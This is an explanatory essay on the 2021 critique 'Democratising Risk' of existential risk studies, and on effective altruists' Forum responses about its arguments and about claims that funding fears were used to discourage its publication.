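# How effective altruists and longtermist researchers responded to "Democratising Risk"

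## What did "Democratising Risk" argue, and what did its authors say had happened to them?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others are longtermists, who think improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists think it is the dominant one. Longtermists give much of their attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Their usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

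Existential risk studies is a small academic field that examines such risks and how to reduce them. It grew largely out of papers the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the early 2000s, and philanthropists fund much of it. The largest longtermist funder in the period covered here was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), two junior members of the field, published a long critique of it, *Democratising Risk*. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. *Democratising Risk* criticised the best-known work of Bostrom, who directed FHI. Cremer and Kemp also thought that Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, shared many of the ideas they were criticising. By their count, Open Philanthropy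 had given FHI more than $14 million.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticised a cluster of ideas that they named the techno-utopian approach, or TUA. Its three parts are strong longtermism, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone who will ever live.

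Together these ideas form an argument. If technology keeps advancing, the future could hold enormous numbers of beings with better lives than ours. Bostrom estimated 10³⁸ simulated minds per century if our descendants colonised the galaxies around us and turned the matter there into computers. A total utilitarian counts every one of those lives, so failing to bring them about would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Avoiding that failure would be an overwhelming duty that might justify exceptional actions.

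Cremer and Kemp did not claim that every author in the field holds the whole package. They called the TUA an "ideal type", in the way that one can talk about capitalism although no two capitalist countries are alike. But they found large parts of it in the field's most widely read books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. (Some of the people they had in mind reject the label.)

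They also thought that few people outside the field share this outlook, but their evidence is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what the public believes, and the authors asked for more research on that. They worried about relying on one unusual view to study something that affects everyone when nobody knows which moral theory is right, though they did not think that an unpopular view must be false.

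### Values inside the definition

Cremer and Kemp argued that this matters most in the definition of existential risk. Bostrom defined it as a threat of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to the potential for "desirable future development", which he tied to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Under that definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years in which people live sustainably and fairly but never develop much new technology. Cremer and Kemp suspected that most people would not put those two futures in the same category.

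Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, looks more neutral because it leaves open what that potential is. In his plan, humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level and then holds a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp thought this was circular, because we need some idea of what our potential is to know which events threaten it, but the discussion that would settle this comes only after we have dealt with the threats.

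"Democratising Risk" considered the natural reply that some events, such as an asteroid strike, would rule out a good future by almost anybody's values. It accepted this for extinction but argued that people agree much less about other outcomes. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality may want a justification for that.

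Cremer and Kemp proposed separating questions about extinction risk from questions about existential risk. Extinction risk concerns how likely it is that every human dies, and by what routes, and people with very different morals can study it together. Existential risk concerns whether humanity has lost its potential, which nobody can judge without a view of what the future ought to contain. They wanted researchers to study the probability of extinction and of lesser global catastrophes as a science, and to keep two ethical inquiries separate from it: one into what makes extinction bad, the other into which forms of society are better. They admitted that the inquiries would sometimes overlap. Their example of the problem with mixing them was Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which journalists kept reporting as the chance of extinction.

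"Democratising Risk" also criticised the field's method. Most books in the field go through hazards one by one, considering whether each could cause human extinction. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also look at how exposed and vulnerable people are, and at what the response to a danger might set off. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet may look safe enough on its own, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive all at once.

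### Expected value and dangerous technologies

Longtermists often compare projects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation by Bostrom that starts from a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist, which gives an expectation of 10⁵² people. Cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point changes the probability by 10⁻²⁰, so the expected gain is 10³² lives. (Bostrom himself claimed only a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰.) With either figure, almost any effect on existential risk, however tiny, will outweigh saving a billion people alive today.

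Cremer and Kemp called expected value a useful theoretical tool in many contexts. They objected to using it where the probabilities are tiny and mostly guesswork, because a number makes a personal hunch look like a measurement. They also argued that the value assigned to each outcome depends on a moral theory, which isn't visible in the final figure.

Cremer and Kemp also raised the puzzle of Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Longtermists usually answer that the risk from AI, for example, is nowhere near that small. Cremer and Kemp thought this answer didn't solve the general problem, since it gives no guidance on risks that really are remote.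 They suggested a plausibility threshold, below which researchers would stop devoting money and attention to a risk. They also granted that there are good arguments on the other side and that further theory might solve the puzzle.

"Democratising Risk" also criticised differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones instead of halting technology in general. By the field's own estimates, most of the danger in the coming century comes from new technology, yet its members rarely ask how to stop the dangerous parts. Cremer and Kemp blamed this on technological determinism, the assumption that someone will eventually build any powerful technology. They doubted that anyone can tell decades ahead which inventions will be risky. They also saw no reason to think that adjusting the pace of many connected technologies worldwide would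 be easier than an outright ban or moratorium.

"Democratising Risk" used weather modification as its historical example. The United States used the technology in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, and according to the paper, a 1976 convention against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. This case counts against the idea that stopping is never possible, though it cannot show that states would give up something as profitable as AI.

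### Extreme measures and the case for democracy

Cremer and Kemp thought that studying existential risk could itself make the world more dangerous. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and no emergency is bigger than the end of humanity. Fear of nuclear war gave the US president sole power to order a launch and led to a great deal of secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubted that either had made Americans safer.

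Cremer and Kemp's main example was Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might devastate civilisation by default. Bostrom discussed worldwide real-time surveillance as a defence, with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Several readers objected that he was exploring a hypothesis and not proposing a policy. Cremer and Kemp had expected this objection, and pointed out that he published in a policy journal, with a box headed "Policy Implications", and presented the idea to a popular audience in a TED talk. They did not accuse longtermists of wanting a police state, but wrote that Stalin used communism to justify dictatorship even though Marx never meant it to.

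"Democratising Risk" proposed democracy as the remedy, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore defines it. She means rule by many people who think in different ways and have equal power over the decision. They deliberate together, then combine their preferences, for instance by majority vote. Elections are only one way of doing this, and a procedure can be more or less democratic.

"Democratising Risk" argued for democracy partly on grounds of fairness, because a risk to everyone is everyone's business. It also argued that democracy leads to better decisions. Cremer and Kemp relied on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found, in theory and in computer models, that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a less diverse one whose members are individually better. Landemore built on that work to argue that inclusive democracies will, on average, choose better than the wise few. Cremer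 and Kemp also thought democracy would guard against extreme choices. Someone who followed the TUA's arithmetic could recommend sacrificing a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future, but a body of ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to do so.

"Democratising Risk" called for a wider mix of people in the field, surveys of what the public hopes for, and citizens' assemblies to debate and approve policies before governments adopt them. It left much of the detail open, including who would convene an assembly on behalf of the whole world.

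### What the authors did not claim

The authors presented their criticism as coming from within longtermism. In a Q&A under their post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, they wrote that people should of course work on existential risk and that "We are both longtermists", though probably not of the techno-utopian kind. Asked whether the field should abandon the TUA entirely, they answered no, and said that those who believed in it were free to continue as long as nobody pressed everyone else to do the same.

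The paper is a little harder to interpret. In the introduction, Cremer and Kemp call the TUA too flawed and too risky "to rely on", and in the conclusion they encourage scholars to add to the range of frameworks by "revising or abandoning the TUA". This is an invitation to individual researchers, which fits what they said on the Forum, but someone who read the conclusion first could reasonably take it as something stronger.

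### The account of the review process

In her Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) described the paper as the most emotionally draining she and Kemp had ever written. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She wrote that many EA readers had responded as one would hope, disagreeing respectfully and improving the arguments, but that others had accused the pair of lacking rigour and having bad intentions. She said that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in the process.

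Cremer's most serious charge was against a group of reviewers, often senior scholars. They told the authors that the TUA did not exist, or did not dominate the field, and that the community welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, they then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend funders. She said they warned in private that criticising central figures in EA could cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," but argued that the fear did damage either way. She called this a chilling effect, in which people hold back criticism because they fear the consequences, even if no one has threatened them. She reported that some EAs had thanked the authors privately and asked not to be named.

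In a later comment, Cremer narrowed the charge. She and Kemp had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and her dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that the fear was misplaced. She was troubled that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had shared the fear and acted on it. She declined to name them, to protect their privacy, so the accusation rested at this stage on her word and Kemp's.

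The post did not mention an earlier draft of the paper. A commenter later reported that Emile Torres, a philosopher who had become one of longtermism's harshest critics, claimed to have co-authored a late version. Cremer replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft that she was invited to work on in December 2020, and that she had wanted to change its tone and content. She said the collaboration ended because of those differences and because Torres had already published large parts of the draft separately. She acknowledged that Torres's reputation among EAs had also been a factor. She also said that the people who discouraged publication had not known about that draft.

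### One post for two subjects

The preprint went online on 28 December 2021. In September 2024 it became a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a collection of work by researchers in and around CSER. Cremer and Kemp (2024) changed very little, and kept the disputed passages on Bostrom. They added an opening summary, blunter than the original, in which they say the TUA fits the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk.

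Most of the replies came sooner, within days, and responded to the Forum post. Cremer had announced the paper there in a sentence and a link. Nearly all the rest of the post described how people had treated the paper and listed reforms that went well beyond the ones it proposed. Readers could assess the paper by reading it, but hardly any could assess her complaint about its treatment, because the people involved were anonymous and the conversations were private.

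The paper's arguments and the reported pressure on its authors were also hard to discuss together. A reader who criticised the section on expected value could look like another EA dismissing a critic, and a reader who expressed sympathy over the lost friendships could seem to be endorsing the case for citizens' assemblies. One commenter found it hard to respond to either subject without feeling that they were neglecting the other. Another wished that there had been two posts. Some complained that the thread focused on the paper instead of the pressure, and at least one, who came back to it later, had the opposite complaint.

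## How did longtermists defend their methods?

Longtermists defended their methods mostly in the comments under Cremer and Kemp's Forum post. Several agreed with large parts of "Democratising Risk", and the person who argued hardest for its account of democracy thought democratic methods would be a terrible way to hand out grants.

### Breadth and missing counterarguments

Rubi, a first-time poster on the Forum, thought the paper was poorly argued because it tried to do too much. Cremer and Kemp would raise a problem, cite a source or two and move on without giving the other side's answer. Rubi's main example was differential technological development. They had written that it was "unclear why" adjusting the pace of many technologies should be more feasible than banning the dangerous ones, and Rubi asked whether none of their 20 or more reviewers had been able to tell them.

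Cremer granted that there were arguments for it, but replied that hardly any peer-reviewed evidence justified making it a cornerstone of policy. She said people should read the paper as something like a research agenda. It took firm positions on a few matters, such as diversity in the field and democratic control of policy, and otherwise listed open questions. She also thought the critics' demands conflicted, since they wanted a narrower paper that answered more objections. By her account, a reviewer of an earlier draft had asked the authors both to focus on one section and to compare the TUA with all its alternatives.

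Rubi answered that people argue against something by pointing out unanswered questions and doubtful assumptions, and that the request had been for the most obvious counterarguments, not all of them. Rubi seems right, and the research-agenda defence also fits badly with an introduction that calls the TUA too flawed to rely on.

Other commenters more or less explained why AI is hard to stop. There is a lot of money in it, the research goes on in many countries, and experts don't agree that slowing down would be good. One commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up the advantages of new technology without some kind of global governance, which Cremer and Kemp also distrust. Another pointed out that enforcing a ban on research requires some intrusion into people's lives, and also gave the likely reply that an early ban needs less drastic enforcement than a late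 one. A commenter named David noted that there are precedents for bans in the largely successful prohibitions on using and testing nuclear and biological weapons.

Some defenders denied that the field neglects bans. One said they had regularly seen proposals within EA to stop or regulate AI development, but when somebody asked for public examples, nobody gave any. The case is clearer in biology, where EAs had helped lead calls to ban gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Cremer and Kemp had noticed this exception, and suggested in a footnote that AI might get gentler treatment because it is central to the techno-utopian vision and gain-of-function research is not. They gave no evidence about anyone's motives, and the much larger commercial rewards from AI would explain the difference just as well.

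### Surveillance and other extreme measures

Cremer and Kemp wrote that Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that extreme, ubiquitous surveillance is needed. A commenter objected that Bostrom's claim is conditional, saying that if technological progress makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, extreme surveillance and policing may be one of the few ways to prevent it. Bostrom said he wasn't sure that the condition was true. He also warned that despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, that people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

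Cremer answered that what mattered was who read Bostrom and what they took from his work, not whether he was speculating. She said he had made "turnkey totalitarianism" the centrepiece of public interviews. The commenter still thought that "Democratising Risk" was misleading and that it could have reported Bostrom's hedges and then argued that he took the risks too lightly.

Another reader, more sympathetic to Cremer, made roughly that argument. This reader thought a few sentences on the dangers of worldwide surveillance might be enough in a work of analytic philosophy, but not in a policy journal. The reader said Bostrom should have either labelled the piece as philosophy, to be applied to the real world only with extreme care, or discussed the history of totalitarian surveillance and how his own proposal could go wrong.

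The critics are right about the wording, because the paper's sentence drops the condition. Cremer's reply moves from what Bostrom argued to what effect his writing might have. That is a fair concern, but she did not point to any official he had influenced. A better reply is in a passage that Cremer and Kemp quote from Bostrom's policy recommendations, where he says that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the dangerous technology. Governments would then have to act while still unsure whether the hypothesis was true, so the "if" gives less protection than it appears to.

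"Democratising Risk" warned that astronomical stakes could make almost any action look justified. John Halstead, whose work on climate change the paper had criticised, objected that one could say this of any view that ranks problems. By the same reasoning, he argued, concern for the billions of animals that suffer on farms each year would justify terrorism. Someone replied that the difference is one of degree, since longtermists think the future matters many orders of magnitude more than anything else and are therefore more likely to ignore other considerations.

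A third commenter listed warnings against fanaticism that people in or near the movement had published since 2008, and found that the paper cited none of them. Citing them would have made the paper fairer, but I doubt it would have removed Cremer and Kemp's worry that other people would borrow the argument and leave out the warnings.

### Tiny probabilities

Halstead thought "Democratising Risk" was unfair about who had found Pascal's mugging, a problem for expected value. He said Bostrom was among the first to raise it in the academic literature, and that the Global Priorities Institute, a longtermist research centre in Oxford, had done far more than its share of the work on it. He agreed that nobody had a satisfying solution, but thought the alternatives to expected value had received less attention and had serious problems of their own.

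His example was voting. By his figures, the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election is below one in 10 million in most states, yet many people think voting is worthwhile because so much depends on the result. If the better candidate would leave each of 300 million people $100 better off, the total benefit would be $30 billion. A one in 10 million chance of producing that benefit is worth $3,000, which is enough to justify an hour in a queue. If we followed a rule of ignoring such small chances, we would not vote.

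One commenter replied that perhaps we should not vote. If enough people stayed at home, each remaining vote would be more likely to decide the election, and voting would become worthwhile again. Another commenter thought the result would still be absurd, because the side whose supporters were rational enough to ignore tiny chances would lose to the side whose supporters were not.

The voting example counts against a threshold that is set too high. But Bostrom's calculation involved changing a probability by 10⁻²⁰, which is ten trillion times smaller than one in 10 million, so a threshold could easily be low enough to include voting and still exclude his example. Such a threshold would still have trouble with small actions that have a larger combined effect. If a million people each cut a risk by one part in a trillion, each contribution might fall below the threshold, although together they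 would cut the risk by one in a million.

Cremer and Kemp had also suggested a looser test, "a simple threshold or plausibility assessment", and elsewhere they defined "plausible" as consistent with our background knowledge. A tied election is plausible in that sense, however unlikely, so the voting example doesn't count against this test. The test also rules out the wizard's offer to Pascal. But it is vague, and longtermists would say that catastrophe from AI passes it easily.

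An anonymous critic of EA complained that Halstead had attacked a throwaway remark and ignored the bigger problem, that existential risk researchers invent probabilities for poorly defined events and then use them in policy documents. That is a fair complaint about how people use the numbers, but it includes no alternative. As another commenter pointed out, a speculative risk can be as deadly as a well-documented one, so a rule of favouring the best-evidenced dangers could also go badly wrong.

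### What counts as democratic

The longest argument was about democracy. A commenter who had written a doctoral thesis on democracy used three cases to argue that the paper's principles would also lead to unacceptable conclusions.

He began with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. He wrote that its authors are disproportionately well-educated white men from the West who care more about the environment than the average voter does. He asked whether a citizens' assembly should replace the IPCC if a homogeneous group of experts should not try to influence governments. Private donors were also spending $5 billion to $9 billion a year on climate causes without asking any electorate, so perhaps, he suggested, they should give the money to their governments. Finally, he wrote that most people a few hundred years ago held abhorrent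 views about women, animals and other races, and asked whether Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have kept quiet.

Cremer replied that the paper never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that democracy is a procedure, not to be equated with governments that hold an occasional vote. David added that the IPCC is already fairly democratic in the relevant sense, because it has hundreds of authors from around the world and works by consensus. He argued that a procedure can be more or less democratic without anybody counting votes, and that experts can advise within an inclusive process without running it. His opponent withdrew part of the claim about the IPCC, but pointed out that the definition Cremer and Kemp took from Landemore includes equal decision-making power and some way of adding up preferences.

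David was right that the first two cases rely on too narrow a view of democracy. But his opponent had read the definition correctly, and Cremer and Kemp asked for approval by ordinary citizens, which is a stronger requirement than any the IPCC has to meet. On philanthropy, David ended up largely agreeing with the critics. He thought democratic control of grants would make it impossible to fund long shots or find causes that most people neglect.

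The case of Bentham and Mill is weaker. Cremer and Kemp did not claim that minorities are usually wrong, and a reformer can argue for an unpopular policy while accepting that other people have to approve it. David's more modest version of their point was that a small, unusual group should look at how similar groups have gone wrong.

The remaining question was whether ordinary people would decide well. One commenter proposed, as a thought experiment, that Open Philanthropy let a citizens' assembly allocate its existential risk budget after hearing from its staff. He thought a strong case for longtermism should persuade a random group of people. The thesis's author expected an assembly to cut spending on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The first commenter replied that this was only an intuition, and that nobody could judge an assembly by whether it copied the existing budget, because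 that budget was what they were arguing about.

The critics had some evidence that more democracy isn't always better. Independent central banks seem to produce better results than elected politicians do, and many theorems about the wisdom of crowds assume that voters do not share a systematic bias. Another reader brought up the Covid lockdowns, which were among the most illiberal policies in history and were often very popular. Their popularity counts against the claim that ordinary citizens will reliably restrain extreme measures in an emergency, whether or not the lockdowns were justified.

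### Future people and the division of labour

Rubi also complained that the paper did not discuss how to include future generations, who cannot vote. A commenter compared this to the American South after the Civil War, where the Union installed military governments to protect the rights of African Americans. Military rule was undemocratic in one sense, but so was the alternative. Similarly, if most of the people affected by our decisions are not yet born, an assembly of living people excludes the majority.

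This is a good objection to the idea that a vote among living people settles what is fair. It gives less support to the existing arrangement, because future people did not choose longtermist researchers to represent them either. The commenter acknowledged that the strength of the objection depends on how far one already accepts longtermism.

The same person questioned whether the field needs to be representative. They argued that people with different moral views care about different things, and that each view does best by its own standards if its supporters have extra influence over what matters most to them. Longtermists care unusually strongly about existential risk and have little say in most other fields, so letting them dominate this one could be a trade that benefits everyone.

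Somebody replied that this works only while the research has little effect on anyone else. If longtermists were seriously pursuing worldwide surveillance, the people under surveillance would want a say. The original commenter mostly agreed, but added that dominating a small research field is not the same as dominating policy, since democratic governments consult many other groups. Cremer and Kemp had argued that the field's influence was already growing, noting that a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, that, as prime minister, Boris Johnson had referred to Ord, and that a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government. These examples show that officials were listening to longtermists, but not that they did whatever longtermists asked. I find the division of labour convincing for research, but much less so for policies that affect everybody.

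### Do the priorities need techno-utopian assumptions?

One commenter, who made grant recommendations, argued that someone could reject most of the techno-utopian approach (TUA) and still reach similar conclusions. He imagined a person with no interest in transhumanism who wants 8 billion ordinary humans to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who values future generations at 1% of the present one. He thought this person would, for many practical purposes, make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

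He did not do the calculation himself. If people live for 80 years, then 100,000 years is 1,250 lifetimes, and with 8 billion people alive at a time, that makes 10 trillion lives. If each counts for 1% as much as a present life, together they count for as much as 100 billion present lives, or 12.5 times the number of people now alive. Extinction would therefore be far worse than the deaths of 8 billion people, even if there were never any space colonies or digital minds.

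But the answer depends heavily on the weight. At 0.01%, the same 10 trillion future lives count as only 1 billion, an eighth of the present population, so the living matter more in total. The two groups count equally at 0.08%. The answer also depends on how long humanity lasts. If it has only 1,000 years left, even a weight of 1% makes future lives count as only 1 billion.

Some people would choose a weight of zero. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Someone with that view may still work hard to prevent extinction, but not for the sake of the 10 trillion lives.

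The example also leads to much less extreme trade-offs than Bostrom's figures do. With a weight of 1%, extinction would be as bad as 108 billion deaths, counting the 8 billion people who would die. Cutting the risk by Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ is worth about a billionth of one life. To match saving a billion people today, the person in the example would have to cut the risk of extinction by almost one percentage point.

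So the commenter was right that worrying about extinction doesn't require the whole TUA. This helps longtermists defend their choice of problems, and another reader thought that AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were reasonable priorities under many moral views. But two people can agree that a pandemic might kill everyone and still disagree about whether to prevent it with better vaccines or with cameras in every home. The sum doesn't show which measures are acceptable, and that was a large part of what worried Cremer and Kemp.

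### Two pieces of evidence

A reader who later returned to the paper checked two of its factual claims, including that a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed weather modification research. According to this reader, the history that Cremer and Kemp cite for this claim also describes serious technical difficulties and repeated cycles of hype and disappointment. The technology may have stalled largely because it didn't work very well, in which case the example is poor evidence that governments can stop a technology that works.

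The other claim was that democracies make war less likely. The research cited for it concerns the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. Whether democracies fight less overall is a separate question. On that question, the reader cited a review of the evidence in Greg Cashman's textbook *What Causes War?*, in which most studies found either no link or an "exceedingly weak" one.

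One could still defend part of the claim, since a world with more democracies would contain more pairs of countries that are unlikely to fight. But Cremer and Kemp offered it as evidence that democracy works as a fail-safe because voters restrain their own governments. That argument requires democracies to be more peaceful towards all countries. The reader said that finding this mistake made them more sceptical of other confident statements in the paper that they were less able to check.

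### What defenders conceded, and what the authors changed

The same reader thought the paper's section on definitions was good and accepted that researchers should distinguish extinction risks from other existential risks. The grantmaker also thought "existential risk" was ambiguous and that researchers might do better with narrower terms, though he suspected most disagreement about the size of the risks came from different expectations about the future. The commenter who had defended the division of labour agreed that the definition makes the field's boundaries depend on ethical assumptions. A fourth commenter accepted that the terms were badly defined but doubted that defining them better would solve the field's main problems.

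The paper also persuaded the grantmaker to put less weight on technological determinism, though he still expected advanced AI to be hard to stop. He wanted more research into ways of influencing technology besides speeding up some technologies and slowing down others.

Cremer and Kemp made no matching concessions in the 2024 chapter. They kept the passages on Bostrom, the sentence about differential technological development, the suggested probability threshold, and the claims about weather modification and about democracy and war. The counts of citations and grants still date from 2021.

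Cremer and Kemp's main revision is to the definition of "existential ethics", their name for the study of which forms of society are better. The preprint tied this closely to human potential. In the chapter, they say that it also covers how societies should be structured in the present. They also moved from a footnote to the main text their suggestion that researchers might begin by specifying the dystopias that most moral theories would reject, which should be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

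## Were the critics silenced?

The rest of the discussion concerned Cremer's account of what happened before publication. She accused senior researchers of discouraging the paper because they feared funders would punish critics, and she worried that people in EA censor themselves as a result. She left open whether funders would have punished anyone.

### Would funders have punished the authors?

Several funders replied publicly under Cremer and Kemp's post. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of EA's founders, wrote while on holiday that he had only skimmed the paper but was sorry that people had discouraged Cremer and Kemp from publishing it. He offered to fund red teaming (work that looks for flaws in an idea or plan) of EA, longtermism, or the practical conclusions people draw from them. He asked anyone interested to email him and said he would try to consider their suggestions,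 or pass them on, by the end of January.

A grantmaker called Nick, probably Nick Beckstead, wrote that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions in any of his funding decisions. Beckstead had recently left Open Philanthropy to run the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Someone writing for Open Philanthropy, probably Karnofsky, agreed, was glad that the paper was out, and added that whoever had warned the authors about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker in the movement, said it was interested in paying for critiques of popular EA ideas.

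These promises offered critics some protection, because the funders made them in public and would have been embarrassed to break them. But they came from the people critics were said to fear, and they could only rule out deliberate retaliation. A grantmaker who sincerely means to ignore past criticism might still judge the critic's next proposal a little more harshly than it deserves.

Aaron Gertler, who had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the organisation behind the Forum, looked at the grants instead. FHI had dozens of researchers and regularly received new money from Open Philanthropy, and he found it inconceivable that a single paper would end that funding. CSER did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. Gertler disclosed that he would start a job at Open Philanthropy within days, on 3 January.

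His argument doesn't depend much on trusting him, since anyone could look up the grants. But it has gaps. An institute without a grant can still hope for one, and FHI's funding could continue while a junior researcher who had annoyed someone influential struggled to find their next job.

Gertler had also spent a lot of time looking for a "smoking gun" without finding one. Torres claimed to have spent months gathering reports of censorship from all over EA. According to Gertler, the section of the resulting article about people being "canceled" contained one actual incident, in which a moderator deleted a Facebook post in 2013. He said the moderator now thought it was a mistake. Gertler admitted that he was more trusting than most people, and that things might be going on in private that would appal him. He had seen important people give weak answers to good criticism, but he had never seen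 them stop funding someone for it.

Another commenter, who worked at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, had published several critiques of research by organisations with the same funder while working there. They thought critics with good arguments had little to fear. This testimony is useful, but criticising an organisation's research is probably safer than criticising its funders' outlook.

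Cremer, replying to Gertler, also thought the fear was misplaced. Nobody in the thread, including the person making the complaint, gave a verifiable example of a funder punishing a critic.

### Did senior researchers discourage publication?

Cremer thought Open Philanthropy might behave well while people lower down acted as if it wouldn't. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021. In a small field with one funder of that size, people may be careful even if they have never seen it retaliate.

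A commenter named Lukas found it hard to believe that anyone had told the authors to avoid criticising central figures because the criticism might cost EA funding. He said it sounded like something only a cartoon villain would say. He asked why reviewers who thought the paper was unfair wouldn't say that, instead of raising a worry that made EA look even worse.

Joey, another commenter, replied that they had heard this advice "multiple times from different sources in EA". Someone else had heard it too, and offered to compare lists of sources. Others tried to explain how a well-meaning person could give such advice. One commenter pointed out that most of EA's money came from a few very rich people, who gave partly because they trusted the movement's central figures, and that damaging this trust could reduce donations to everyone. Lukas wondered whether the advice had come from people who liked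 the authors and were worried about their careers.

Lukas changed his mind after a call with Cremer. What she told him privately convinced him that some people with credentials or a track record in longtermist research had discouraged publication because of concerns about funding. He thought this had happened because of a combination of specific features, and that not every part of EA faced the same pressure. But he thought something similar could happen again.

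This is the best evidence in the thread for Cremer's main accusation, because Lukas had started out doubting it. But it is still one person's judgement of information that Cremer supplied. She published no names or documents, and readers could not ask the reviewers for their account. No reviewer had come forward to deny the story, and Lukas had earlier given that some weight. It is weak evidence, because a denial would have identified the reviewer as one of the people under suspicion.

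Cremer said more about the reviewers' motives in a 2023 essay for Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She wrote that some EAs had urged the authors not to publish because they thought that the authors' institutions might vanish and that the paper could prevent vital donations. Someone who believes that a small institute is helping to prevent human extinction, and that it depends on a few donors, could sincerely think that publishing one paper wasn't worth the risk.

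One commenter suggested a less sympathetic explanation through an invented story about a research director at a charity evaluator who thinks a new employee's paper is poor and mostly political. The director doesn't want to make an enemy by saying so, and blames the funders instead. The commenter had no evidence that anything like this had happened to Cremer, and another person called the story a thinly veiled "character assassination". Some reviewers could in principle have mentioned funding to avoid a more awkward conversation, but they would still have been teaching a junior researcher that criticism loses funding.

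People also disagreed about how bad the reported conduct was. Cremer had written that the reviewers "tried to prevent" publication, and Rubi asked what that meant. One reader took it to mean strongly advising against publication, and thought this mostly sounded reasonable, if unpleasant, because nobody had forced the authors to do anything. This reader had heard of much worse in other academic and professional settings. Someone else considered this kind of pressure an attempt to shut down ideas. How bad it was depends on who gave the advice. Cremer said that some of these people had influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs, so their advice could sound like a warning rather than a colleague's opinion.

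### Were other people keeping quiet?

The reader who found the episode mostly reasonable had also pointed out that the paper was now public. A commenter replied that this couldn't show much, because people say there was no censorship when a paper comes out and never hear about the papers that don't. The commenter added that most censorship is soft and works by discouraging people in advance.

If suppressed papers are invisible, the lack of examples is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, but it doesn't support Cremer's side either. To show that critics were silenced, someone has to find people who held back and ask them why. One commenter suggested an anonymous survey of EA academics to find out whether there was something they all thought but were too scared to say.

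There was no survey on this question, but there were anonymous comments. One commenter agreed with much of "Democratising Risk" but wrote that saying so under their own name would end their career. They also alleged "emotional blackmail and quasi-censorship" at several existential risk organisations. Other users downvoted the comment, and one explained that it made strong claims without evidence. The commenter replied that the people affected should decide what to reveal, and that details about funding would probably identify them.

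We can't assess the allegations in this form. The comment is better evidence of fear, because the writer evidently chose not to use their name. The private thanks that Cremer reported also suggest fear, but we can't tell from either how common it was or whether it was justified.

Moderators warned the anonymous critic about rude comments elsewhere in the thread. They also suspended another user for two weeks over a comment containing several serious insults, apparently aimed at the same critic. The moderation doesn't look designed to protect the movement from criticism, though it isn't evidence about hiring or grants.

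Besides fear of losing money, the effort that criticism took could keep people quiet. A commenter with experience of professional risk management said they had struggled to get EAs to listen to suggestions that the movement was thinking about risk badly. Unless they put in huge amounts of time, they usually got downvotes or accusations of attacking a straw man. Cremer and Kemp both had full-time research jobs and had still found the work draining. The commenter thought that producing even a half-decent critique could be almost impossible for someone without such a job.

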